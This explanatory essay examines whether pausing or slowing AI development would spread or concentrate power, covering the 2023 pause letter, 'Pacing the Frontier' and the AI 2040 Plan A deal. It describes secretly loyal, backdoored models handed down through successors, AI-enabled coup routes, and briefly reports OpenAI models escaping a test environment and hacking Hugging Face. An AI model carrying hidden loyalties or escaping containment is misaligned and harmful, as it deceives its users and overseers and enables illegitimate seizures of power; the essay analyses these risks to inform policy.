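# Concentrated Power as a Reason For and Against Pausing AI

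## What a pause is and whose power is feared

Most proposals to pause or slow the development of artificial intelligence are based on safety, because developers may build systems that nobody can control. Another concern is power concentration, meaning that advanced AI could shift economic, political or military control to fewer people or institutions and weaken the checks on them. Some people who fear this want AI to slow down so that no one gets too far ahead. Others expect a slowdown to protect the leading companies, expand the power of the governments that enforce it, or help a rival state.

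Both camps made their case in July 2026. On July 9, the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit, published *AI 2040*, a scenario in which the US and Chinese governments delay superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human ability, from 2030 to 2040. The group counts concentrated power among the dangers that a slower timeline would reduce, according to Axios' *First look* (2026), and it wants several companies in several countries to advance together. On July 28, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, published *The AI Future Is for Everyone* (2026) in the Wall Street Journal. He wrote that if only a handful of institutions have superintelligence, "they will inevitably exercise a controlling ..." (quoted in Fortune, 2026). As a safeguard, he proposed making the technology available to everyone.

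Zuckerberg and the AI Futures Project both want many parties to have advanced AI, but they disagree about whether fast progress brings that about or prevents it.

### The terms of the argument

The frontier is the most capable AI systems at a given time, together with the few developers able to build them. The group is small largely because of compute, the hardware and processing used to train and run models. According to the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), most researchers treat the amount of computation used in a training run as a good proxy for how powerful the resulting system will be. Many pause proposals therefore set their threshold as an amount of compute.

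Training produces a model's weights, a very long list of numbers. Some companies keep the weights on their own servers and sell access to the model. Others publish them as open weights, so anyone with suitable hardware can run and modify the model. Publication is hard to undo because companies can't recall downloaded copies. Open-weight models don't always trail far behind the frontier. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* reported that Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, reached frontier-level performance in July 2026.

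An intelligence explosion is very rapid AI progress driven by AI systems that do AI research. Each model does more of the work of building the next, and each generation arrives sooner than the last. Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher quoted in Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, compared the critical point to a runaway nuclear chain reaction. The process ends in recursive self-improvement, in which a system designs and develops its own successor without human help. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, said in mid-2026 that it had not reached that point. Its *When AI builds itself* reported that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged in May 2026, but that people were still much better at choosing what to work on. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark put the chance of a model fully training its successor by the end of 2028 at more than 60 per cent, according to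 Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

A decisive strategic advantage is a technological or military superiority large enough for its holder to dominate all others. People who fear concentrated power worry that an intelligence explosion could turn one developer's or country's lead over others into such an advantage. A six-month lead means a somewhat better product when everyone improves slowly, but it could mean a system generations ahead if AI research ran many times faster.

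### Kinds of pause

A pause is a temporary stop to the development of AI systems above some level of capability or compute. Its effect on the distribution of power depends heavily on who has to stop, and where.

A general freeze stops every developer at its current position, so their ranking doesn't change. The closest current proposal is a full shutdown, which the AI Futures Project calls Plan S. Zvi's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* explains that the group is sympathetic to Plan S but expects such a deal to be unstable and hard to sell.

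A frontier-only cap stops the leaders and lets those behind them continue up to the limit. The best-known example is an open letter, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). It asked laboratories not to train anything more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's model of that month, and left a laboratory with a weaker model free to work up to that level. A stranger version appeared in a post that the programmer Willison (2026) quoted in June 2026. The laboratory with the top-ranked model would agree not to use it for frontier research, while everyone else would have access to it. The post's argument was that the frontier would then stand still by definition and no dangerous imbalance would open up. That is too quick, because a rival with access to the best model could use it to build a better one, and the frontier would have moved after all. (The writer did not want a slowdown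 anyway, and preferred to open up self-improving AI as widely as possible.)

In a unilateral pause, a single company or country pauses while its rivals continue. OpenAI provided a small example in July 2026, after its models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the breach had forced the company to pause its model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

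A slowdown reduces the rate of frontier progress without stopping it. *AI 2040* is the obvious example, though the economy still grows by about 85 per cent in 2032–33 in its scenario, according to the summary of an interview with its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. The scenario also includes a halt in the mid-2030s, once AI outperforms top human experts, and companies that are behind may catch up to that level. One plan can therefore be a slowdown in some years and a frontier-only cap in others.

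Earlier writers sorted pauses differently, by timing and purpose. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, a summary of a 2023 debate among people worried about AI, distinguished four types. A simple pause stops work for a fixed period, such as six months. A surgical pause starts just before AI becomes dangerous and lasts almost as long as the lead over less careful rivals. For example, if the West were two years ahead of China, it could stop for slightly under two years. A regulatory pause lasts until governments have built an agency that can vet new models, and a total stop has no planned end. Only the surgical pause takes its length from the lead, so it requires the leader to know how large the lead is, and the summary concedes that the leader might not.

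### Four kinds of concentrated power

"Concentration of power" covers at least four different fears, and people who use the phrase often have only one of them in mind.

One kind of power people fear is that of a few companies over a market. Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, takes the dangers of advanced AI seriously but objects that safety has become a reason to let "a handful of private companies decide who can work at the frontier." The Centre for Future Generations' *Advanced AI possible futures* extends the concern beyond model developers to chip suppliers and data centre owners, since everyone else depends on them too.

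Another feared power is that of a government over its citizens. In *Liberty by Design*, Fisher explains how AI could remove a restraint that few people notice. Institutions need human workers, who can refuse an order, resign or alert the public. Most soldiers would not fire on civilians even if ordered to, which limits what a commander can attempt. An automated army would have no soldiers who could refuse. In the interview with 80,000 Hours, Kokotajlo describes a quieter way for a government to lose restraint. Once AI does most of the work, the government has less reason to care about people whose labour it no longer needs.

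A third fear is that whichever country gets superintelligence first will gain power over the others. Kokotajlo thinks this shift in the balance of power could itself cause a world war. Willison (2026) reports in *Open letters about AI development* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, worries in particular about authoritarian governments building stronger models than American ones.

The last is the power of a small group inside an AI project over everyone else. The group might be executives, officials or a few engineers, and the project might be private or public. Kokotajlo pictures a few giant armies of AI "supergeniuses" under the command of a few chief executives, or of one president. One way a group could gain this power is through a secret loyalty, where someone with access to training makes a model serve a particular person or company while it appears to serve its users. This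 differs from market power, because a company with many competitors could still sell a government a system that secretly obeys someone else.

A policy can reduce one of these and increase another. *AI 2040* would have developers publish how they train their models, and *Total research transparency would be nice*, an essay by a staff member of the evaluation group METR, sets out both sides of that. Publication would make secret loyalties much harder to insert into systems that governments and militaries depend on. It would also require the United States to give up much of its lead over China. A reader who fears a cabal inside an American company gains from this policy, and one who fears Chinese dominance loses. (Someone in a third country who fears American dominance might gain twice.)

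In the summer of 2026, the Trump administration restricted and selectively released frontier models for about two months. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had to suspend two of its models entirely for several weeks, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers. These measures reduced the companies' control over their own products and gave more discretion to officials, who, in Nolan's account, acted with few rules and little transparency.

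People sometimes disagree even about whether a pause would make abuse of power easier or harder. In an online exchange titled *AI 2040 is it actually a deal*, one participant responded to the worry that the proposed deal would make mass surveillance easier by arguing that a race would be worse. Under the deal, the participant said, more companies and countries would have frontier AI and the public would see far more of how developers train it, so companies and governments would find abuse harder. The participant conceded that only a full shutdown could seriously claim to be less frightening in this respect. The argument depends on whether the openness survives in practice, because the monitoring needed to enforce a deal could continue after the transparency that makes it tolerable has ended.

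### From the 2023 letter to "Pacing the Frontier"

The modern argument about pausing began on 22 March 2023 with the Future of Life Institute's letter. It called on all laboratories to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, in a public and verifiable way, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly. Ordinary AI research could continue. Laboratories and outside experts were to use the time to write shared safety rules, while governments set up new regulators and began to track large pools of compute. The letter also raised the issue of power, arguing that decisions about whether to risk losing control of civilisation "must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders." By September the letter had more than 30,000 signatures, according to the Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts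 Call for Regulation* (2023), but the six months passed without the pause.

The organisers of the 2023 debate could not find anyone to argue for a simple six-month pause, Astral Codex Ten recalls. Most people thought the companies needed more than six months to prepare for their next big training run anyway. Critics also predicted an overhang, in which hardware keeps improving during the pause and AI then jumps forward when it ends. They feared, too, that the most careful developers would be the most likely to obey and so would lose ground. The Future of Life Institute had answered that last objection by saying that six months was too short for others to catch up. One participant, Quintin Pope, thought centralised power was the biggest threat from AI. Pope favoured rules that help small laboratories catch up and opposed rules that would concentrate AI in a few big and supposedly safer companies.

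Anthropic returned to the idea in *When AI builds itself*, which Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced* dates to 4 June 2026. The company said the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development, but it did not call for a pause or announce one of its own. It promised research into the verification systems that a credible pause would need. If such systems existed, Anthropic expected that it would slow down or pause, provided that other developers "at or near the frontier" verifiably did the same. That wording would keep the leading companies level with one another but leaves open what a developer far behind them may do, so the proposal could be close to either a general freeze or a frontier-only cap.

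A coordinated pause would require well-resourced laboratories in several countries to stop on the same terms, and each would have to be able to check the others. Someone would also have to decide what triggers the pause, what lifts it and who judges. Anthropic admits that training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos, and that labs have an incentive to cheat because whoever continues in secret could take the lead. It argues against stopping alone for the same reason, saying that a unilateral pause would change who the front-runner is and accomplish little else. That argument is plausible, but it also serves the interests of a front-runner.

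The Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (2026) treated Anthropic's post as a return to the 2023 call for a pause and disputed the post's premise that self-improving software leads to an all-powerful autonomous system. The concern is indeed much the same, but Anthropic's request is weaker, since it wanted the means to stop later and the 2023 letter's signatories wanted an immediate stop.

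"Pacing the Frontier", which employees of the leading AI companies published on 28 July 2026, asks for even less but has a much broader group of signatories. It asks only that the US government support an international effort to develop technical and governance tools "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development." It doesn't ask any company to slow down now, and it sets no threshold, date or length for a slowdown. It had 1,134 signatures on the day it appeared, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026), and 1,324 by 2 August, by Willison's count. Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta signed it, and Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it. About half of the early signatures came from Anthropic. Some critics attribute the whole effort to profit, a suspicion close to the charge of regulatory capture,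 in which regulation comes to serve the firms it regulates.

The signers wanted quite different things from it, but all of them could sign a request for tools. Among those Zvi quotes, Gao thinks survival depends on a coordinated slowdown, another OpenAI employee opposes stopping, and a third, Micah Carroll, can imagine an urgent need for an indefinite ban.

The statement gives one reason for wanting those tools, which is that AI may advance faster than people's ability to understand or control it. It does not mention the concentration of power or specify who would decide when to slow down and whose work would have to slow. Axios reported that Altman wants government, rather than any one company, to hold the tools and make the decisions.

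## Why rapid progress could give the leader lasting power

People who want to slow AI down because they fear concentrated power usually worry that AI will take over the work of AI research and speed up progress. A developer or country that was a few months ahead would then have far better systems than anyone else. Its leaders would use those systems to make money, break into computer networks or design weapons, until they were so strong that courts, rivals, voters and employees could no longer stop them.

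Each step in that argument depends on an assumption. Automation has to speed up research, not just make it cheaper. Rivals have to stay behind long enough for the lead to matter. Better AI has to give the leader power outside the data centre before institutions respond. Someone can therefore believe that AI research is about to speed up enormously and still doubt that anyone will dominate the world as a result.

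*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes the most confident version of the argument, the "dominance doctrine". On this view, once AI does all the research, the pace of progress depends only on how good the best systems are at research. Any gap between the leader and the rest "could only grow over time", so even a small lead becomes insurmountable. This is true only under some conditions.

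### From automated research to faster progress

In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), including researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, assess whether automation would accelerate research. They think software matters most in the near term, because a developer can use a software improvement in further research almost at once, while better chips take years of manufacturing and construction. If AI matched expert researchers at today's running costs, one frontier developer's existing compute could support the equivalent of at least millions of them, compared with the thousands that the companies now employ.

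A bigger workforce doesn't guarantee faster progress, since good ideas get harder to find. Chan and colleagues represent the balance between these two effects with a number, r, the returns to research effort. Progress slows if r is below 1, even as the workforce keeps growing, continues at a steady rate if r is exactly 1, and accelerates if r is above 1. They cite central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 for three subfields of AI research. If r stayed at those levels after full automation and nothing else slowed progress, the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about 18 months.

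Several obstacles could slow or prevent a software-driven explosion in AI progress. Researchers need compute to test their ideas, and if experiments have to grow in proportion to frontier training runs, the limited data suggest that software alone can't produce an explosion. It is not yet known whether experiments have to grow this way. Training runs can also take three months or more, regardless of the researchers' ability, and some tasks may take a long time to automate. The estimates of r are also uncertain because they rest on limited historical data and simplified models.

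Recent trends support those who expect AI progress to accelerate. At Anthropic, the share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 per cent in March 2026 to 26 per cent in August. Chan and colleagues judge that the productivity gains are not yet large enough to set off an explosion but are probably getting close. OpenAI's GPT-6 still fails some debugging tasks that experienced researchers can finish in hours or days.

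### How a lead of months grows

If capability grows by a factor of G each year and the follower is on the same path L years behind, the leader's capability is G^L times the follower's.

If G is 10 and the lag is eight months, or two-thirds of a year, the leader is about 4.6 times ahead. If progress runs ten times faster, so that ten years' worth of growth happens in one, and the lag is still eight months, the leader is about 4.6 million times ahead. The table gives the same calculation for shorter lags. All the numbers are illustrative, not forecasts.

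| Follower's lag | Ratio when capability grows tenfold a year | Ratio when progress runs ten times faster |
|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 4.6 | 4.6 million |
| 4 months | 2.2 | 2,150 |
| 1 month | 1.2 | 6.8 |

Tenfold growth is at least a realistic starting point. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse estimate that effective training compute, which treats better algorithms as if they were extra hardware, was growing by more than ten times a year. They also estimate that GPT-4 had something like ten million times the effective compute of GPT-2, counting improvements made after the main training run. GPT-2 wrote grammatical nonsense, while GPT-4 could answer sophisticated questions about science and law. A lead of millions of times in effective compute is therefore roughly the gap between those two models, which is huge but doesn't make the leader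 millions of times more powerful.

The size of a future lead also depends heavily on what speeds up, so any single figure for it is a guess. Automated researchers can improve algorithms quickly, but they can't build new data centres at the same rate. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that physical training compute grows about 4.5 times a year and algorithmic efficiency about three times. If only the algorithms speed up tenfold, an eight-month lead produces a ratio of about 4,000. But Anthropic has informally estimated that improvements after the main training run add another factor of three each year, and if those speed up as well, the ratio is back above six million.

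If the follower is on the same path as the leader but L years behind, the ratio between them equals the factor by which the leader grew over the last L years. That ratio rises if the growth rate is rising, stays the same if the growth rate is steady, and falls if the growth rate is falling. So the dominance doctrine is right only if growth keeps speeding up (r stays above 1) and the lag doesn't shrink.

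MacAskill and Moorhouse give an example of two economies that follow the same accelerating growth curve, with one slightly ahead. The leading economy is about 20 times larger at one point and about 150 times larger one unit of time later, although its head start in time hasn't changed. Under ordinary exponential growth, the ratio would have stayed the same.

### Why the lag might shrink

The 4.6 million figure relies on the strong assumption that the follower stays eight calendar months behind while the leader makes almost seven years of ordinary progress in that time. If both developers speed up at the same moment, perhaps because both get the same idea, the follower still has the same amount of work to do but does it ten times faster. Eight months of catching up becomes about 24 days, and the ratio is 4.6 again.

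Copying can have a similar effect. Chan and colleagues suggest that the spread of capabilities could help preserve checks on power, and they cite a May 2026 finding that open models trail the best closed ones by four months. Staff also take ideas with them when they change employers. In episode 46 of AXRP, an AI safety research podcast, host Daniel Filan suggested that these moves and "some good old corporate espionage" might stop one laboratory from getting far ahead. His guest, Tom Davidson, agreed that staff moves narrow the gap between laboratories somewhat. Stealing a model's weights can close most of the gap in a day, but the gap reopens if the thief lacks the compute to keep improving the model.

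The faster growth may also be temporary. Suppose the leader progresses at ten times its old pace for three months, then hits a bottleneck and returns to that pace. With the same illustrative numbers, its advantage rises from 4.6 to about 800 and stays there for five months. Then the follower reaches the same breakthrough, has its own three-month burst, and is again 4.6 times behind. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, a profile of the problem for people choosing careers, lists this possibility among the reasons that power might stay distributed, since laggards could catch up if the rapid progress stopped early.

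Even that temporary lead could be dangerous, because for several months one developer would have vastly better AI than everyone else. If its leaders could use those months to gain lasting power, it wouldn't matter that the follower caught up later. They could also try to extend the lead. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, lists ways to do this, such as buying more chips, sabotaging competitors and lobbying for restrictions on them. The paper is from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to very advanced AI.

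### What a small group could do with the advantage

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar ask how a few people, or even one, could take over a country by using AI that surpasses top human experts at things like weapons design, strategy and hacking. They identify three developments that would make this easier.

One danger is an AI workforce openly loyal to a single leader, who would no longer be restrained by needing people who can refuse orders. A president could bring this about by arguing in public that military robots should obey the commander-in-chief, perhaps without any secret plot. Davidson told AXRP that current US law might allow it. The president wouldn't need a technical lead either, because someone who commands an obedient robot army has little need for brilliant strategic advice. Faster progress makes this danger worse mainly by leaving less time to decide whom the robots should obey.

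Secret loyalties depend more on the lead. A chief executive who has replaced the company's researchers with obedient AI could order it to make the next generation secretly loyal. That generation would do the same to its successors, and some of those might end up running military systems. Auditors would have to look for the hidden loyalty using weaker AI than the company used to hide it, so a larger lead makes detection harder.

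Exclusive access to powerful capabilities depends most directly on the lead, which can be over the public as well as over a rival company. Developers use new models internally for months before releasing them, and Forethought warns that once progress accelerates, "a delay of months could represent an enormous capabilities gap" between a project and the public. The formula for a lead applies here too, with the public as the follower. Access may also narrow inside the project, because a company that has automated its research no longer needs to give its best models to many employees. The few people who run two evenly matched companies could therefore still extend their lead over everyone else.

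The most extreme route from there to a coup is through industrial power. In one of the report's scenarios, a company automates its research, then its other work, and builds factories and versatile robots on a huge scale. When officials worried about its monopoly try to split it up, its chief executive has the robots make a fleet of tiny armed drones. Plotters could also hack the military's autonomous weapons, if it already relies on weapons that share the same flaws. They might not need to control much of the military. Davidson, drawing on a book by Naunihal Singh, explains that soldiers tend to back whichever side they expect to win. A coup could succeed if 10 per cent of an automated force obeyed the plotters and the other 90 per cent did nothing in a constitutional crisis.

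On the AXRP podcast, Davidson acknowledged obstacles to an AI-enabled coup. If a company planted a secret loyalty in a model and someone kept a copy, better tests could expose it years later. Militaries would probably use hundreds of specialised AI systems rather than one general model, and it might be very hard to build hidden control into all of them while contractors and security staff looked for flaws. He put the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at about 10 per cent, but called the number "very made up" and wondered whether it should be higher.

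The authors mostly propose ways to share and supervise power. They want developers to write rules that stop AI from helping with coups, audit models for secret loyalties, and share capabilities with several independent parties. They want governments to improve oversight, buy military AI from more than one provider, and avoid merging AI development into a single project unless other risks require it. Davidson thinks that even two separate developers would provide much of the benefit, because each could audit the other's systems and one company's AI could shut down a robot controlled by the other's.

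They don't recommend a pause or slowdown in either the summary or the full report. But they say the safeguards have to be ready by the time AI can give real help with a coup, and they fear that good rules may come too late because the capabilities could arrive quickly. They also mention that regulators could require approval before certain dangerous developments. This might delay a project, but they propose it as a way to spread decision-making.

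That slower progress would make a coup less likely is therefore an inference, though it seems a reasonable one. Auditors and legislators would have more time, and a delay of a few months would set outsiders back less. But the inference doesn't cover every kind of slowdown, since the authors list lobbying for restrictions on competitors as one way a front-runner could extend its lead. Davidson has since come closer to the idea. In their paper, Chan, Davidson and their colleagues urge governments to develop ways to "pace and constrain" the growth of automated AI research. They also warn that a badly designed mechanism could let a government slow down every company except its favourite.

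### Why institutions need time

Courts, elections and legislatures can limit a leader's power only if they act before the leader is too strong. MacAskill and Moorhouse explain why these institutions might act too late by imagining the scientific and political events of 1925 to 2025 happening in ten years. In this scenario, the Manhattan Project starts in October 1926, and the bomb falls on Hiroshima three months later. The Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, thought that a 24-hour deadline would have led to a quite different and much riskier decision.

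Technology can speed up while people and their procedures don't. If everything sped up equally, history would just happen faster. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare the mismatch to a century of normal technological change in which everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. They also give an example from the Covid pandemic, when the US drug regulator held a key meeting on the Pfizer vaccine almost a month after the trial results came out, possibly because it had to announce such meetings at least 15 days ahead. This happened even though nearly everyone wanted the regulator to hurry. If progress ran ten times faster, a four-year presidential term would contain as much of it as 40 years did at the old pace.

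This supports slowing down, but MacAskill and Moorhouse don't draw that conclusion. They say explicitly that they aren't arguing that rapid progress would be worse than progress at the usual pace, and they recommend preparing for it. Their proposals include having democratic countries share out data centres and the chip supply chain, and they think agreements to share power are feasible only if people work on them before an intelligence explosion. Forethought argues for starting early because even powerful people have an interest in limits on power while they don't know who will end up with it. Once one party is clearly winning, it has much less reason to agree to such limits.

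Power could also concentrate without a coup or any other moment that people would recognise as a takeover. 80,000 Hours illustrates this with a scenario in which an invented company, Apex AI, automates AI research in 2029, with competitors only months behind. Fear of China leads the US government to merge all American AI development under one council, where Apex gets three of the nine seats and supplies the AI advisers. By 2035 the executives of Apex and another company could seize control outright but don't need to, because their systems draft most of the proposals, evaluate the options and filter what everyone else reads. Apex's short lead mattered because the company used it to get a permanent place in an institution.

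Faster economic growth can also give a country a lasting advantage, though over a longer period. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that if the US economy had grown at 1.5 per cent a year from 1950 to 2020, instead of about 3 per cent, it would have ended up roughly the size of Germany's. AI could make such gaps larger and open them within a few years. 80,000 Hours considers the extreme case, in which a country or company keeps a monopoly on advanced AI and outgrows the rest of the world combined. It regards this as speculative. The monopoly would have to last a long time while everyone else had a strong motive to break it.

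The early leader could also claim assets that remain valuable after its technical lead has gone. MacAskill and Moorhouse mention minerals, sites for power stations, patents and, eventually, resources in space. A follower that caught up in capability would still need assets that the leader already owned.

The claim that such power would last is easier to defend than the claim that anyone will get it. People have resisted rulers by withholding their labour or using force, but neither works well against a regime that has automated its economy and army. 80,000 Hours adds that AI systems could keep enforcing a ruler's values after the ruler dies, and that a single global power would have no foreign enemies to bring it down.

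### Does capability become power quickly?

One objection is that AI's effects on the world have lagged far behind its test results. Many people shown the scores of mid-2026 models ten or twenty years ago would have expected AI to hold enormous political power by now, or at least to have eliminated a large share of office jobs. These critics don't rule out a sudden jump in capability, but they think anyone who predicts a matching jump in power should explain why the next decade will differ from the last.

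The critics suggest several explanations for the lag. Models may do well on tests that resemble their training data and less well elsewhere. Slow steps in a business or government may hold back the rest. Or many clever workers may fail to build on one another's results, as has happened in some academic fields. The critics expect the AI industry to gain power gradually, until control over AI matters about as much in 10 to 20 years as control over the American or Chinese military does now.

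Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project denies that he accepted the idea of a sharp takeoff uncritically. He has published forecasts since 2021 and thinks they have held up well overall. He concedes that he overestimated the effects of AI persuasion. But AI companies' revenue has grown faster than his group predicted in its earlier scenario, *AI 2027*. He also argues that using AI to speed up AI research is itself an effect on the world, and probably the most important one.

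That last point is a good answer to part of the objection. A developer can automate its own research without waiting for customers, regulators or other industries to change how they work, so slow adoption elsewhere is weak evidence about whether a lead will grow. The jump in automated work at Anthropic between March and August 2026, for example, would hardly show up in employment figures.

This answer is weaker on whether greater capability would lead to power. Factories, weapons and supply chains require physical work and other people's permission. Chan and colleagues accept that even generally superhuman AI might not speed up technology very much, because experiments take time and someone has to produce specialised materials. Hacking and persuasion face fewer of these delays, so a sudden grab for power would more plausibly begin there than with a secret drone army. Distrust could also cause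 delays. 80,000 Hours notes that people who suspect AI systems of having their own goals will deploy them less, and would-be dictators will hesitate to rely on them.

The critics still expect power to be concentrated, since they forecast that whoever controlled AI would have something comparable to a superpower's army within 20 years. But the problem would be much less urgent, because legislatures and courts would have years to respond and rivals would have time to catch up. That would weaken the case for slowing AI down on these grounds. If capability does turn into power within months, checks on that power have to be in place beforehand.

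## The case for slowing down to spread power

Supporters of a slowdown who fear concentrated power hope the extra time would let companies and countries behind the frontier catch up. They also hope it would let the public learn what developers are building before anyone uses it, and let legislatures and courts write new rules while the people they need to restrain still have to obey them. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* argues that an institution with some power at one stage of AI development can use it to write rules that preserve its power at the next.

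Slowing down does not spread power by itself. Three companies could work in secret through a ten-year slowdown and still be the only three at the frontier when it ended. People who want a slowdown in order to spread power therefore tend to ask for openness and sharing as well, while people who want one purely for safety may not.

### Who gives power as a reason

The AI Futures Project makes the argument most explicitly. It thinks the current race will probably end with AI that nobody controls. But even if companies get their AI to obey, it expects a tiny group or a single person to control "the world's only army of superintelligences for some months". Those systems would offer their owners options, some of which would amount to taking over the world. The project guesses that the heads of the leading companies understand all this and carry on because each believes a rival chief executive or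 Xi Jinping would be worse. Kokotajlo also estimates that if there are at most five companies, each running a million copies of one to three top models, about ten minds would make almost every important decision.

Among politicians on the left, Senator Bernie Sanders comes closest to this argument. When he called for a moratorium on new data centres in December 2025, he said he wanted to let democracy catch up with the technology and to make sure that its benefits don't go only to the richest 1 per cent. On the right, Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump, signed the Future of Life Institute's October 2025 call for a ban on superintelligence. That call lists losses of freedom and control alongside human extinction, so we can't tell from his signing it which danger worries him most. In his own criticism, he usually attacks technology billionaires and their influence.

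Irreplaceable, a new American campaign group, wants every politician to endorse "a say, a stake, and a slowdown". The first two are demands for power over decisions about AI and over its proceeds. The group's *Our Plan* describes a contest between "Big AI", which has the money, and a movement that has more people. Irreplaceable hopes to organise people who are angry about data centres, electricity bills, layoffs and what AI is doing to their children, and to have binding federal rules in place by 1 January 2030.

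Most other supporters want a pause mainly for safety. PauseAI, a campaign group founded in 2023, wants governments to stop training of the most powerful general systems until developers know how to build them safely and keep them under democratic control. The second condition concerns power, but the group campaigns mostly about extinction and other catastrophes.

These motives lead to different demands. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's launch post for its plan put the chance that continued research ends in extinction or a loss of human control at 98 per cent. The commenter wanted to limit advanced AI knowledge to researchers with security clearances, and to have the United States and China station officials in each other's laboratories. That might slow research a great deal, but the two governments and the cleared researchers would then know far more about AI than anyone else. Another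 participant pointed out that if someone discovered a very efficient way to build superintelligence, each government could run it without the other noticing. Kokotajlo was open to stricter limits if there were political will for them, but worried that they would make it harder for the public to judge the risks.

He also admits that critics have some reason to be suspicious. In the discussion of *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, he says many readers assume that safety advocates would happily concentrate power to stop AI from taking over. He concedes that various past proposals did roughly that, and he thinks the current plans of Anthropic and OpenAI are "basically that or worse".

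### How Plan A would spread power

*AI 2040: Plan A* is the fullest attempt to design a slowdown around this concern. It recommends an international deal and predicts what would follow if governments adopted it. In the scenario, the United States and China reach agreement in 2029, when an intelligence explosion is too close for either government to ignore.

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, by Scott Alexander, who wrote a little of the scenario, explains how two governments that don't trust each other could make the deal work. The governments start with hardware. Only a few companies design advanced AI chips and only a few factories make them, so the governments can order these suppliers to sell only to licensed customers, and send inspectors to check. Older chips are mostly in enormous, hard-to-hide data centres, and sales records lead to many of the rest. The search would find 98.5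 per cent of them, by the scenario's estimate. The chips then go into approved data centres, where each country can monitor what the other is doing.

Next, the governments set a ceiling on AI capability and raise it together. OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Alibaba and others remain separate companies and can sell what they train, but none may go above the ceiling. During the halt in the mid-2030s, AI systems at roughly the level of the most brilliant humans work on making their successors trustworthy.

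The ceiling stops the leaders from pulling away, but the followers still have to learn how to reach it. The proposal relies on total research transparency for this. *Total research transparency would be nice* explains that, roughly speaking, everyone could see what an AI researcher can see, including training code and model designs, and could run the same experiments. A company could keep its finished model to itself, but any other company with as much compute could build a comparable one.

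Who can take part then depends on compute. Smaller countries would receive some as a condition of joining the deal. Alexander reports the authors' forecast that in 2035 about ten companies, spread over three to six countries, will have at least a quarter of the leading laboratory's compute. He describes the alternative to the deal as a race among about three big laboratories in each of one or two countries. Ten companies would be a clear improvement on that, but still a small number. The scenario's website describes dozens of companies catching up with the frontier, which is consistent with the forecast only if many of them reach the ceiling with far less compute than the leader.

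The two governments that control the chip supply would decide how many chips everyone else gets. Alexander calls the other countries "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers" and says the deal doesn't strictly need them. Friedman objects in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that Taiwan, South Korea, Japan, the Netherlands and the European Union have their own interests and leverage, and would bargain over sovereignty, security guarantees and access to technology. He thinks this makes the plan less realistic, but it might also make the result fairer, since countries that bargained hard before joining could end up with a real vote.

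The plan would also spread money. In the scenario, the American government pays every citizen a yearly dividend tied to the supply of compute, which rises from $25,000 in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035, after adjusting for very steep deflation. The signatories also keep AI-driven growth inside special economic zones that all of them can monitor, partly to stop one country from outgrowing the other. If the American economy grew by 150 per cent a year and China's by 100 per cent, the American economy would become about nine times larger relative to China's in ten years. The dividend would make people rich without giving them much control, and a government that no longer needed their work could later reduce it unless voters could still stop it.

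### What happens if the deal collapses

The plan lets companies build more data centres while it holds back research, which creates an overhang of compute. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* warns that if the deal broke down, the resulting race would be much faster and more dangerous than if nobody had tried the plan. Forethought thinks this risk matters little to someone who is already almost certain of disaster, but a lot to someone who expects a shortage of compute to prevent an intelligence explosion, because the plan could supply the missing compute. People who fear concentrated power should also take this warning seriously, since a sudden race on ten years' worth of new hardware could produce the widening leads they wanted to avoid.

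The plan relies on "mutually assured compute destruction", in which each country can disable the other's AI hardware, so a government that breaks the deal can expect to lose its own. Alexander says the chips would eventually contain cryptographic software that lets either country halt them, and cruder kill switches would be used until that software is ready. Friedman says the plan also puts Chinese data centres in Canada and American ones in Mongolia, but doubts that making both sides vulnerable would make them comply.

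*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* and its author's later comments give more specific reasons for doubt. Radar can detect a missile launch, and each nuclear power knows the other would see one, but the warning sign of a forbidden AI project might be a report from experts who disagree among themselves. A government could also use the switch for unrelated reasons. For example, if China's economy depended less on AI chips than America's, China might gain by destroying everyone's chips. Chinese leaders, in turn, might not want to give such a switch to an unstable American president.

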